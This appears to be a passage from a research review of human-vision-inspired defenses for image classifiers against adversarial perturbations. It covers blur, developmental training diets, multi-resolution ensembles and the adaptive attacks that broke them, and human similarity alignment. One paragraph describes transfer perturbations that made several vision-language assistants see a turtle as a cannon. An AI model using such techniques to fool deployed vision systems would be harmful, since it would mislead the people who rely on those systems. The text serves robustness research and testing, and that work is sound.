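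A blurring defense needs to be tested against attacks that compute gradients through the blur. Such attacks were possible in the 2022 study because its blur layer was differentiable. Shao and colleagues say that layers of this kind alter the gradients used in white-box attacks, which suggests that the attacks did go through the blur but doesn't confirm it. They also warn that smoother gradients could explain some of the improvement.

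Blur has performed well in more recent tests, but only against attacks that did not take it into account. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, compared blur with their own method, which reduces an image to a few color levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighboring pixels. They tested DINOv2, an image encoder that many vision systems share, at an attack budget of 3/255. PGD reduced its classification accuracy from 94.9% to 0%, and blurring the attacked images brought accuracy back to 88.6%. Under a stronger attack, designed to survive changes to the image, accuracy after blurring was 69.7%.

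Belousov and colleagues also tested against an attacker who knew about the defense, and blur alone kept 67.4% accuracy. But as they describe it, this attack imitated the reduction in color levels, not the blur, so 67.4% is only an upper limit on the blurred model's robust accuracy. The same problem affects their preferred combination of dithering and blur, which scored up to 79.4%.

Low-frequency attacks give a better idea of what might happen. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) reports that adversarial examples are much denser among low-frequency changes, so attackers can find them more easily by searching only there. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) used such changes against the top four defenses from a 2017 competition. Each defense processed the image before passing it to adversarially trained classifiers, and one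 did so with a smoothing filter.

The researchers put the processing step from each of the four defenses in front of the same adversarially trained network. They computed perturbations on that network alone, without accounting for the processing, and used only the lowest 18% of frequency components. The four steps still added almost no protection against these perturbations.

The budget in that test was 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet, and people could see the low-frequency changes. This counts in favor of the humanlike approach, because a defense that forces an attacker to make visible changes has partly worked. However, Maiya and colleagues found that low-frequency perturbations on the larger datasets can be invisible to people, so forcing an attacker to use them doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice.

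### What is lost with fine detail

Removing detail also makes ordinary images harder to recognize. Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a filter that kept only frequencies up to about 22 cycles per image in each direction, and so removed nearly all of the human channel. They tested the network on clean images and 12 kinds of corruption, but not against adversarial attacks.

| Test images | Ordinary network | With low-frequency filter |
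|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 70.8% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 40.3% |
| Changed contrast | 44.5% | 34.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 49.0% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 41.9% | 60.0% |
| Average of the 12 corruptions | 50.9% | 52.4% |

The filter helps when the damage is mostly in fine detail. Fog and changes in contrast mainly affect low frequencies, so a network that relies only on low frequencies does worse on them. The filter lowers accuracy on clean images by 5.4 points, compared with an average of 8.5 for adversarially trained ImageNet models, but the protection from adversarial training has held up under strong attacks.

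The loss of accuracy can be much larger when a task depends on small objects or precise counts. Belousov and colleagues blurred the input to PaliGemma, a vision-language model, and asked it questions about unattacked photographs. Its accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 91.0% on yes-or-no questions, but from 72.7% to 56.9% on questions answered with a number. Their blur was strong (σ = 3). A milder one would reduce accuracy less but would also remove less of an attacker's fine detail.

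## Training on images that sharpen as infant sight does

A permanent blur removes detail that a network needs for some tasks. Newborns also see a blurred, faded world, but their sight improves over months and years. Some vision scientists think people learn to recognize objects by their overall shape because they can see little else as infants. Engineers can imitate this development by degrading a network's training images heavily at first and less as training goes on. The trained network then classifies ordinary sharp images.

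The most detailed version is the developmental visual diet (DVD), which its developers introduced in 2025 and revised in 2026.

### From vision tests to a training schedule

The DVD researchers collected published measurements of three abilities from birth to age 25: acuity (how fine a detail people can see), contrast sensitivity (how faint a pattern they can see) and color vision. They fitted a smooth curve to each. Each epoch, or pass through the training images, corresponds to an age, and the curves determine how to process the images at that age.

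The researchers blur the image to simulate an infant's acuity. A newborn has roughly 20/600 vision, which means seeing at 20 feet what an adult with normal sight can see at 600. In a picture 224 pixels wide, this corresponds to a Gaussian blur with σ of about 9 pixels, which halves the amplitude of a wave with about 5 cycles per image and removes nearly all detail above 15 cycles. At adult acuity, σ is 0.3 pixels. To simulate the development of color vision, they mix the picture with a gray copy of itself, starting with only the gray copy and ending with full color.

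For contrast, they split the image into waves with the Fourier transform and delete every wave with less power than a threshold:

threshold = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P is the power of the strongest wave in the picture, C is contrast sensitivity as a fraction of its peak, and t is age in months. β sets the threshold at birth, and λ controls how quickly it falls. Power is amplitude squared, so with β = 1/10,000, a newborn's picture loses every wave with less than a hundredth of the strongest wave's amplitude. The threshold falls to zero when C reaches 1.

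The curves are determined by human measurements. The researchers chose β, λ and the number of months per epoch by trying a range of values on a small dataset and comparing the resulting shape bias and accuracy. They describe the contrast step as an approximation. A more realistic version, in which sensitivity also varies with spatial frequency, gave about the same shape bias, so matching human development exactly doesn't seem to matter much.

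### The trade between shape bias and accuracy

The main experiments trained ResNet-50 for 300 epochs on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories. Three variants of the diet differ mainly in how fast the network's simulated age increases during training, but also in their contrast settings.

| Network | Months of age per epoch | Epochs to reach age 25 | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
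| Ordinary training | none | none | 34% |
| DVD-P | 4 | 75 | 70% |
| DVD-B | 2 | 150 | 83% |
| DVD-S | 1 | 300 | 90% |

DVD-S comes close to the 96% shape bias that people show on cue-conflict images. When development is slower, the network trains more on degraded images and its shape bias increases.

DVD-P had twice the shape bias of the ordinary network and was also more accurate, classifying 65.03% of ecoset images correctly compared with 62.99%. DVD-B's shape bias was 13 points higher than DVD-P's, but its accuracy was about 6 points lower, which put it about 4.3 points below the ordinary network. An engineer who only wanted a good classifier would therefore choose DVD-P, though a vision scientist modeling human judgments might accept DVD-B's lower accuracy.

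The shape bias also persists through later training on clear images, unlike the bias learned from stylized images. DVD-B developed a strong shape bias by the equivalent of 20 months, or ten epochs, and largely kept it until the equivalent of age 25 as the images became clearer.

A second test suggests that DVD networks use whole shapes. The researchers showed them scenes, such as a market or a forest, arranged to form the outline of a cat or a guitar. The DVD networks named the hidden shape more often than the other models tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old. Networks trained on stylized images did poorly despite their high shape bias.

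### Contrast matters more than blur

The researchers trained networks with every combination of the three abilities to find out which one matters. Contrast alone gave a shape bias of 73%, and acuity alone gave 41%, only slightly above ordinary training. The larger effect of contrast is surprising because earlier work on infant vision had concentrated on blur.

The researchers' explanation is that strong low-frequency waves outline objects, while weak ones carry little more than uniform texture. Blur keeps both, and the contrast threshold removes the weak ones. But fine detail in photographs also tends to consist of weak waves, so the threshold removes much of it.

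Contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than acuity, so a network trained with the contrast step sees degraded images for longer. The researchers suggest that this gives contrast a more lasting influence. Training with blur that fades as slowly as the contrast threshold would help separate the effect of the kind of degradation from the effect of its duration. Each combination was trained only once, though the gap between 73% and 41% is large.

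A network that saw the newborn, childhood and adult images in random order made fewer shape choices than one trained on them in chronological order. The difference appeared after about 20 months of simulated age and persisted. This is evidence that the diet increases shape bias partly through the order of the images, and not only by adding variety.

### How much protection against attack?

The researchers attacked DVD-B and an ordinary ResNet-50 with three white-box attacks. FGM is a one-step attack like FGSM, but it usually limits the combined size of the changes. The table shows accuracy at each attack's largest budget.

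| Attack | Largest budget | Ordinary network | DVD-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.001, or 0.26/255 | 17% | 40% |
| FGM | 0.3 | 13% | 32% |
| PGD | 0.001, or 0.26/255 | 11% | 39% |

The gain is large, and gradient masking probably doesn't explain it. The finished network is an ordinary ResNet-50 with no added noise or filter, and PGD was at least as effective as FGSM, as expected when gradients are reliable. The researchers did not use AutoAttack or an attack designed for this method. AutoAttack might lower the scores somewhat, but the network has no unusual component for an adaptive attack to get around.

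The bigger problem is that a change of 0.001 is only about a sixteenth of the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. VOneNet also did well at this smaller scale but not at 4/255, and the DVD results don't show that these networks would do better.

Other training methods can produce gains like this without making a network more humanlike. In Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison, the newer TorchVision recipe more than doubled a ResNet-50's accuracy under attack at 0.5/255, about twice the DVD budget, while slightly lowering its shape bias. Adversarial training at 1/255 improved accuracy under attack much more, but lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points, almost exactly as much as DVD-B did. The comparison with DVD is rough because those networks were trained on ImageNet rather than ecoset and the attack on them was poorly tuned. Still, it suggests that mild adversarial training would give more protection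 than DVD-B for a similar loss of clean accuracy.

The DVD researchers ran their own comparison with networks adversarially trained at 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. Those networks held up well against the white-box attacks but did worse than DVD-B under what the researchers call black-box attacks. For example, DVD-B was about twice as accurate under impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. The researchers conclude that the diet is a competitive alternative to adversarial training and generalizes better.

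That conclusion depends on counting random noise as an attack. All three of the black-box tests add random noise, which isn't chosen to exploit a network's weaknesses, so they measure something much closer to corruption robustness than to adversarial robustness. The diet does seem to improve corruption robustness a great deal. Under severe damage, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network for noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate for problems such as heavy image compression. It also took less than a quarter of the computing time of adversarial training. These are good reasons to use it where nobody is trying to fool the model.

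It is also unclear whether shape bias causes the resistance to attack. Robustness and shape bias both rose from DVD-P to DVD-B to DVD-S, and contrast was the most important ingredient for both. But the amount of training on degraded images rose in the same order. A network that has learned from pictures without weak waves might respond less to any weak wave, including those in a perturbation, whether or not it recognizes shapes. The shuffling experiment changed shape bias while using the same kinds of images, so attacking the shuffled network would show whether robustness fell along with shape bias.

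### Earlier blur schedules and forgetting

Earlier experiments give reason for caution about the value of starting with poor vision. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida, 2023) recounts a 2018 study in which Vogelsang and colleagues found that networks trained on blurred and then sharp faces could recognize faces across a wide range of blur. Later studies did not find the same benefit for objects.

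Yoshihara and colleagues compared blur schedules using AlexNet and 16 object categories. One network began training on images blurred at σ = 4, and the blur decreased by one pixel every ten epochs until the images were sharp. It was hardly better at recognizing blurred objects than a network that had seen only sharp images. Another network saw a mix of blurred and sharp images throughout training, and it recognized blurred objects about as well as people did. But mixing raised shape bias only slightly, leaving it far below the human level. The researchers did not test any of the networks against adversarial attacks.

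Forgetting probably explains the difference. A network that starts with blurred images learns coarse features, then replaces them once sharper images provide more useful detail. Starting with blur may even do harm. *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* (2019) compared 250 epochs of blurred images followed by 250 of sharp ones with 500 epochs of sharp images. The researchers shrank half of the sharp images in both schedules to imitate distant objects. The network trained only on sharp images was at least as accurate at every object size.

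Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, avoided forgetting by mixing blurred and clear images throughout training. They trained eight kinds of convolutional network on ImageNet. In the strong version, each image was equally likely to be clear or to have a blur of 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels. These networks classified images by shape rather than texture more than 60% of the time and predicted activity in early visual areas better than ordinary networks.

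Their resistance to attack improved much less. Under PGD at 0.001, the budget in the DVD tests, average accuracy rose from 13.6% to 19.6%. With a limit of 1 on the combined size of the changes, it rose from 4.5% to 12.0%. A weaker version, with blur levels estimated from what people see during everyday tasks, reached 7.1%. DVD-B gained 28 points at 0.001, compared with six here, although the two studies used different images and categories. The smaller gain here fits the finding that blur is not the most important part of the diet.

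Training can also keep the infant-like order and prevent forgetting by bringing back some blurred images later. Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025) did this on CIFAR-10 in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*. Their schedule has 13 epochs with a blur of 2 pixels, 27 with a blur of 1, and 160 with mostly sharp images. In the last stage, 6.5% of images still have the stronger blur and 13.5% the weaker one. The table shows results for a ResNet-18, including the share of PGD attacks that succeeded at 2/255.

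| Training | Error on clean images | Error on corrupted images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| Blur schedule | 6.6% | 17.6% | 50.4% |
| Decreasing blur inside the network | 5.8% | 27.9% | 46.2% |
| Adversarial training | 6.2% | 16.3% | 21.0% |
| Adversarial training and blur schedule | 9.0% | 15.8% | 21.4% |

The blur schedule helped a lot with corrupted images but lowered attack success by only four points. Smoothing the network's internal signals, which doesn't imitate an infant's eyesight, lowered it by eight points. Adding the schedule to adversarial training gave no further protection and raised the error on clean images by almost half.

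Even the four-point gain is doubtful, because the attack seems to have been weak. In the mouse experiment, changes of 0.64/255 were enough to fool an ordinary ResNet-18 on half the CIFAR-10 images. An attack allowed changes three times as large should succeed much more than 54% of the time.

Raj and colleagues also tested whether the order matters. A network trained on 20% blurred images throughout, in no particular order, had an error of 18.0% on corrupted images, compared with 17.6% for the schedule. They interpret this as a benefit of starting with blur. But the same schedule and network had an error of 18.8% in another of their experiments, so a difference of 0.4 points could easily be chance. Most of the improvement probably comes from training on blurred images, whatever their order.

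### The ecological vision hypothesis

If mixed training works about as well as an infant-like sequence, the poor vision of infancy may matter less than the imperfect vision people have all their lives. Adults see blur whenever something is out of focus or away from the center of gaze. In *Ecological Vision Hypothesis* (*Annual Review of Vision Science*, 2026), Jang proposes that human vision becomes robust through frequent exposure to difficult conditions, such as noise, blur and partly hidden objects. Networks trained on similar conditions should become more robust and more humanlike. Jang suggests that blur in particular makes vision more sensitive to overall shape and less dependent on local texture, and that networks would benefit further from learning about three-dimensional scenes.

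This hypothesis holds that experience is what counts, so shuffling the images should make little difference, as in the CIFAR-10 results. The developmental hypothesis holds that early limits shape later learning, so chronological order should work better, as it did for shape bias in the DVD experiments. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* that the progression itself is useful. They trained networks without labels on videos that went from gray to color and from blurred to sharp. The tests they list include corrupted images, silhouettes and cue-conflict images, but not adversarial attacks.

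The ecological hypothesis gives a good reason to expect robustness to blur and noise, but a weaker one to expect robustness to attack. People see blur every day but almost never see perturbations computed to fool them, so everyday experience cannot have trained them against such perturbations directly. Any protection would have to carry over from learning to handle other difficulties. In Jang and Tong's experiment, the gain from this carryover was six points against a change of a quarter of one pixel step.

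## Reading an image at several resolutions at once

What people see varies in blur, and it also shifts because their eyes keep moving. The brain can combine these slightly different views of an object, whereas an ordinary classifier gets one sharp, still picture. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tried to imitate human vision by showing a network several degraded copies of each picture at once, both during training and when it classifies. They reported robust accuracy close to or above that of the best adversarially trained networks. Attacks on their networks also produced changes that people could recognize, which seemed to confirm that the networks' perception was more humanlike. An attack designed to break this defense later removed most of the robustness.

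### Eye movements as a model

Even when people stare at one point, their eyes make tiny involuntary jumps called microsaccades. The jumps range from about 2 to 100 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). The center of the eye can resolve details of about 1 arcminute, so even the smallest jump moves the image by more than the finest detail the eye can see. The standard explanation is that this movement refreshes the light-sensitive cells and stops the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that it also makes vision more robust. Larger eye movements vary the view further, because sharpness and color vision both decline away from the center of gaze.

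The same variety should make the model harder to attack. A fine pattern mostly averages out in a coarse copy of the picture, and a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions may stop working when the picture shifts.

### Noisy copies and intermediate layers

The defense first shrinks a CIFAR image, which is 32 pixels wide, to widths of 16, 8 and 4 pixels. It then enlarges these copies to the original size and stacks them with the original, so each pixel has 12 values instead of three. Each of the four versions also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and color.

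Fort and Lakshminarayanan took a ResNet-152 already trained on ImageNet, replaced its first and last layers, and trained it briefly on these stacks. They had to change the weights in very small steps, because with larger steps the network still classified clean images well but did not become robust.

The second step uses the network's intermediate layers. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier on the output of each layer, so every layer made its own prediction. When they attacked the final prediction at 8/255, the attack fooled only the last few layers, and most of the others still recognized the original object. Attacks on an early, middle or late layer likewise fooled mainly the layers at a similar depth.

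This suggests that the other layers could outvote the one under attack. But each attack targeted only one layer, so the experiment doesn't show that a perturbation designed to fool all the layers together would be hard to find.

### How CrossMax combines the predictions

The usual way to combine several predictors is to average their scores, which lets an attacker win by making one predictor wildly overconfident. The third step, CrossMax, limits the influence of any one predictor. Its inspiration is the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. CrossMax works as follows:

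1. From each predictor's scores, subtract that predictor's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any predictor now gives that class.
3. Take the median score for each class, and choose the class with the highest median.

Suppose three predictors score a picture of a dog, and an attacker has made the third classify it as a car. The scores are for dog, cat and car, in that order.

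| Predictor | Original scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6, 5, 1 | 0, −1, −5 | 0, 0, −5 |
| Second | 5, 1, 2 | 0, −4, −3 | 0, −3, −3 |
| Third (fooled) | 2, 1, 14 | −12, −13, 0 | −12, −12, 0 |
| Combined | Average: 4.3, 2.3, 5.7 | | Median: 0, −3, −3 |

Averaging the original scores gives "car", while CrossMax gives "dog". When the predictors are layers of one network, CrossMax uses a high-ranking score, such as the third highest, instead of the median, because early layers are less accurate than late ones.

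A plain median would also have chosen "dog" here, but it did much worse in tests. When the researchers attacked a group of ten networks at 4/255, accuracy was 4% with neither subtraction, 22% with both, and 0% with both in the reverse order. The networks were the same each time, so the rule may have made the group more robust, or only harder to attack by following gradients.

### The claimed results

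Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their networks with the version of AutoAttack meant for randomized models, at the standard budget of 8/255.

| Network | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 89.2% | 41.4% | 65.7% | 25.0% |
| With predictions from all layers | 87.1% | 53.1% | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Three such networks combined | 90.2% | 71.9% | 67.7% | 48.2% |
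| The same, with light adversarial training | 87.0% | 78.1% | 61.2% | 51.3% |

The best RobustBench models at the time scored 73.7% on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100. Without any adversarial training, the new method seemed to come close to the CIFAR-10 score and beat the CIFAR-100 score. After brief adversarial training with a one-step attack, it beat both scores.

The paper itself contains reasons for caution. The CIFAR-10 scores come from only 128 test images, so sampling error alone could move them by about eight points either way. The paper also lists accuracy under each of AutoAttack's two component attacks, and these figures are lower than the headline ones. For the best networks without adversarial training, the lowest were 68.8% on CIFAR-10 and 37.3% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 score already put that network behind the leader.

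The researchers checked whether CrossMax was masking the gradient. In a CIFAR-100 network with light adversarial training, they replaced the final ranking step with an average, and accuracy under attack fell from 57.8% to 39.1%. They considered this drop too small to indicate masking. However, the simplified network still had the random noise and shifts, which can also mask gradients.

### Attacks that people could recognize

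The images produced by attacks were more persuasive than the scores. Attacks on an ordinary network usually add what looks like static, but when Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked their own network, the changes looked like the target class. To turn a pear into an apple, the attack drew an edge that divided the pear into two apples. It turned a cloud into the snow on a mountain and made an elephant green and spiky to resemble a dinosaur. Starting from a plain gray square, it produced recognizable pictures of apples and other objects.

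Researchers say that a network like this has perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that changing an image along the gradient toward a class adds features people associate with that class. Adversarially trained networks often have this property, and ordinary ones do not. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will also be robust. The idea is natural because an attacker who must make an image look like an apple to get the answer "apple" has exposed little weakness in the model.

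However, the attacks on the pear, cloud and elephant could change each pixel value by up to 128/255, sixteen times the 8/255 limit used to measure robust accuracy. Attacks that large might produce a convincing apple even on a network that still has many meaningless adversarial examples within the smaller limit.

### The evaluation and its correction

Zhang and colleagues published the first version of their evaluation, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, in November 2024. They argued that the defense's randomness and its way of combining predictions masked the gradient, and they reported an attack that reduced robust accuracy to nearly zero.

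After failing to reproduce the attack, Fort read the code and found an error. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes it in detail. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds. Each round limited its changes to 8/255 but measured them from the previous round's picture instead of the original. The total change was therefore about 16/255 after two rounds and could in principle reach 160/255 after 20. One resulting picture had a change of 83/255, which is plainly visible. The evaluators quickly acknowledged the mistake, privately and in public.

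In February 2025 Zhang and colleagues released a corrected version, in which they thanked Fort. With every change limited to 8/255, the attack lowered robust accuracy from about 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The defense was more robust than they had first reported, but the attack still removed most of the robustness that AutoAttack had measured.

The CrossMax example shows how the rule can mask gradients. The combined score for "dog" is 0 and stays there if any predictor's scores change slightly, because the subtractions cancel the change. Its gradient is therefore zero. The combined score for "car" depends only on the second predictor, so an attacker can't use its gradient to work out how to fool the first. When the ranking of the predictors changes, the gradient suddenly switches to that of a different predictor.

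The random noise and shifts mask the gradient further. Zhang and colleagues found that the loss rose and fell in sharp spikes around an image, so a single gradient was little help to an attacker. The original evaluation also failed their test of whether an attack is strong enough to be informative. In their own attack, Zhang and colleagues averaged the gradient over the randomness and replaced CrossMax with a smoother rule while searching for a perturbation. A component that had seemed to make the model robust was partly just blocking the attack, as with the saturated networks of Nayebi and Ganguli.

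In a note published before the corrected version, Fort makes two arguments for the defense. One is that the evaluators had tested a small demonstration model. Fort tested a stronger one that used all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under his own adaptive attack at 8/255. This is higher than 14%, but less than half the 48% originally claimed and well below the 42.7% of the best adversarially trained model. A better attack could lower it. No one appears to have tested the stronger model more fully since.

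The other argument is that some successful attacks shouldn't count as the network's failures, because they fool people too. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience two attacked pictures and a short list of possible labels. Most people chose the same wrong labels as the network, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. This is a fair criticism of the 8/255 budget on such tiny pictures, but two examples are too few to tell how often it happens. Based on Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate for CIFAR-10, ambiguous pictures might explain a loss of around ten points, but not a fall to 11%.

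### Why humanlike gradients don't prove robustness

A gradient has a direction and a size. The direction determines whether the attack looks like an apple or like static, while the size affects how large the attack has to be. Near a given picture, the smallest change to each pixel value that fools the network is approximately:

smallest change ≈ lead of the correct class / sum of the absolute gradient values

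Here the lead is the correct class's score minus its rival's, and the gradient is the gradient of the lead. Suppose the lead is 2. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 pixel values, so if the gradient values have an average size of 0.01, the attacker must change each pixel value by about 17/255 to erase the lead. If every gradient value is ten times larger, a change of 1.7/255 is enough, even though the gradient looks exactly the same to a person.

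In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) explain where the humanlike direction comes from. They distinguish changes that keep a picture looking natural from changes that don't, such as static. They prove that a network's gradient points mainly along natural changes if, and only if, very small random noise affects the network mainly through the noise's natural part. Because this condition concerns proportions, a network can meet it and still be very sensitive to both kinds of change.

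Their experiments also show that training CIFAR-10 networks to be more robust makes their gradients more humanlike at first, then less so as the networks become too insensitive to classify well. The initial improvement occurred whether the researchers used adversarial training, random noise or a penalty on large gradients. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) had already found humanlike gradients in networks made robust without adversarial training, by averaging over noisy copies of the input. By contrast, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a network with 43% robust accuracy whose representation of each class looks like noise to people.

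The original paper contains even stronger evidence against relying on recognizable attacks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked ordinary, undefended classifiers and CLIP models. They adjusted perturbations at every size from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels and added them together, rather than adjusting a single full-size perturbation. They also included random noise and shifts. The results were recognizable pictures of volcanoes, boats and Cambridge buildings, although the networks were as easy to fool as ever.

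A recognizable attack can therefore come from the way the attacker searches. The defense builds the same elements into the network, so an attack on it must pass through them. For example, each pixel of the 4 × 4 copy summarizes a block of about 64 original pixels, and the gradient through that copy pushes the whole block in roughly the same direction. This produces smooth, coarse shapes instead of static, whether or not the network is robust.

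The best evidence for a real connection comes from *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022). They trained networks to have humanlike gradients without showing them any adversarial examples. To do this, they added a term to the training loss that compares the direction of the network's gradient for each class with a target direction. The best targets came from a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to turn noise into a realistic picture. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

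| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0% |
| Gradients toward one example picture of each class | 79.5% | 13.5% |
| Gradients toward each class's average picture | 81.4% | 11.2% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training | 82.5% | 37.6% |

The gain from 0% to 24% is probably mostly real, because the trained network is an ordinary ResNet-18 without random noise or a special way of combining predictions. Giving the gradient term more weight made the gradients look more humanlike and the network more robust. On STL, a small dataset with larger pictures, the method scored 43.5% at 4/255, compared with 28.3% for the researchers' own adversarial training.

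These results show that training for humanlike gradients can improve robustness, but not that every network with such gradients is robust. The cruder targets gave a vision transformer almost no protection at 8/255, where its accuracy was 0.2% or less. It is also unclear how much the human likeness of the target matters. Pointing the gradient toward a single arbitrary picture of each class gave more than half the gain of the diffusion model, and any consistent target may make a network smoother. Training toward smooth but meaningless targets would test this. Adversarial training also gave higher clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

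### Uses that remain

Working at several resolutions has been more successful for making images than for defending against adversarial ones. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025), by Fort and Whitaker, develops the idea into a method for getting recognizable pictures out of models such as CLIP that were not trained to generate images. Ordinary optimization tends to exploit the quirks of one model, whereas spreading the changes across resolutions encourages pictures whose content other models can recognize. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the method to study what models represent internally.

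The same property helps attackers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used openly available CLIP models to alter a photograph of a sea turtle so that models would identify it as a cannon, which took about a minute on one graphics card. With a change of 30/255, GPT-4, Bing Copilot and Claude 3 Opus all described a cannon, while Gemini Advanced described a turtle until the change reached 70/255. These models are old and the changes are large, but the researchers did not need access to any of the four. Such attacks can help developers test newer vision-language models.

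Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that the disagreement between layers might also be used to detect tampered images. But a detector also has to withstand adaptive attacks, and an attacker who knew about this one would look for a perturbation that made all the layers agree.

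## Training on human judgments of similarity and importance

People also reveal how they see when they make simple choices, such as which of three pictures is the odd one out or which part of a picture shows what the object is. These choices are much cheaper to collect than brain recordings, and researchers have trained networks on both kinds of choice.

### The odd-one-out task

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) started from THINGS, a public dataset with 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people. They saw photographs of three objects at a time and picked the one least like the other two. Someone who sees a cat, a dog and a truck and picks the truck presumably finds the cat and the dog most alike.

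Researchers can give a network the same test. The network represents each photograph internally as a list of numbers, and multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a similarity score for that pair. The photograph outside the highest-scoring pair is the network's odd one out. Random guessing would match people's answers 33% of the time, and the practical maximum is about 67% because people often disagree.

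Before alignment, the networks in the study scored between 35% and 51%. They were better at fine distinctions, such as between breeds of dog, than at broad ones. One vision transformer placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, which have similar colors, textures or backgrounds. When the three pictures came from very different categories, it agreed with people 36% of the time, barely better than guessing. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that larger ImageNet networks are more accurate but not consistently closer to human similarity judgments.

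### How a teacher model extends the judgments

THINGS has millions of human similarity judgments but only 1,854 pictures, too few to retrain a large network safely. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) found that naively aligning a network with human judgments disrupts the relations it represents between similar images and makes it less useful. The 2025 method, AligNet, therefore uses the human judgments to adjust a teacher model, which then produces training data for other networks.

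The teacher is SigLIP, a large image encoder trained on pictures with captions. The researchers kept its weights fixed and trained a linear transformation of its output, x′ = Wx + b, that made its choices more like people's. A penalty kept W close to a plain rescaling, so pictures that were near neighbors stayed near neighbors. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%.

Next, the researchers sorted the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters using the teacher's output. They drew ten million sets of three, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For pictures a, b and c with similarity scores S, the teacher gives each pair a probability of being the most alike:

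P(a and b) = exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)]

If the cat and dog score 2 and the other two pairs score 0, the teacher gives a 79% probability that the truck is the odd one out. Unlike a single choice, these probabilities also show when options are nearly tied. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned each student network to match the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving its weights far from their original values.

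The student models then matched people's choices on 59% to 63% of the THINGS comparisons. On the broad comparisons, the transformer that had scored 36% matched the majority answer 68% of the time, while individual people matched the majority answer among the others 62% of the time.

### Naturally hard images, but no attacks

Google DeepMind (2025) announced that the method improves robustness. The experiments support this for distribution shift and for ImageNet-A, the set of unaltered photographs that are difficult for classifiers, but Muttenthaler and colleagues report no tests with perturbations computed to fool a network. In distribution shift, the test pictures differ systematically from the training pictures, as when a classifier learns "dog" from some breeds and then has to recognize others. AligNet improved every network on all four benchmarks of this kind, and it raised accuracy on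 ImageNet-A by up to 9.5 percentage points.

A longer preprint of the same work, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), reports average gains of 5.6 points on ImageNet-A and 1.8 points on corrupted images, though SigLIP students got slightly worse on corrupted images. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger encoder, gained almost no accuracy on these tests or lost some, so the benefit may shrink as the starting models improve.

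The preprint also compares AligNet with adversarial training. The figures in the first two rows come from an earlier survey, so the comparison with the third is rough. ImageNet-R consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

| Training of the vision transformer | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7% | 11.3% | 32.8% |
| Adversarial training | 73.4% | 8.8% | 50.7% |
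| Ordinary, then AligNet | 77.6% | 15.2% | 40.2% |

Adversarial training is the best-tested defense against deliberate attacks, yet it lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A. Higher accuracy on ImageNet-A is therefore a poor predictor of how a network would perform under attack.

AligNet also gives little direct reason to expect such protection. Its training compares different photographs, never a photograph with a slightly altered copy of itself. In tests, AligNet changed very little about how the networks' early layers responded to small distortions in patches of an image.

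Even the gains on ordinary tasks came only partly from the human data. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with a teacher not trained on human judgments. Its students still showed most of the improvement in learning a category from a single example, and the human data added a small but consistent amount. The human data may matter more for distribution shift. The teacher improved after training on its own judgments, and some students scored higher than it did on one benchmark.

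### A theoretical argument for alignment

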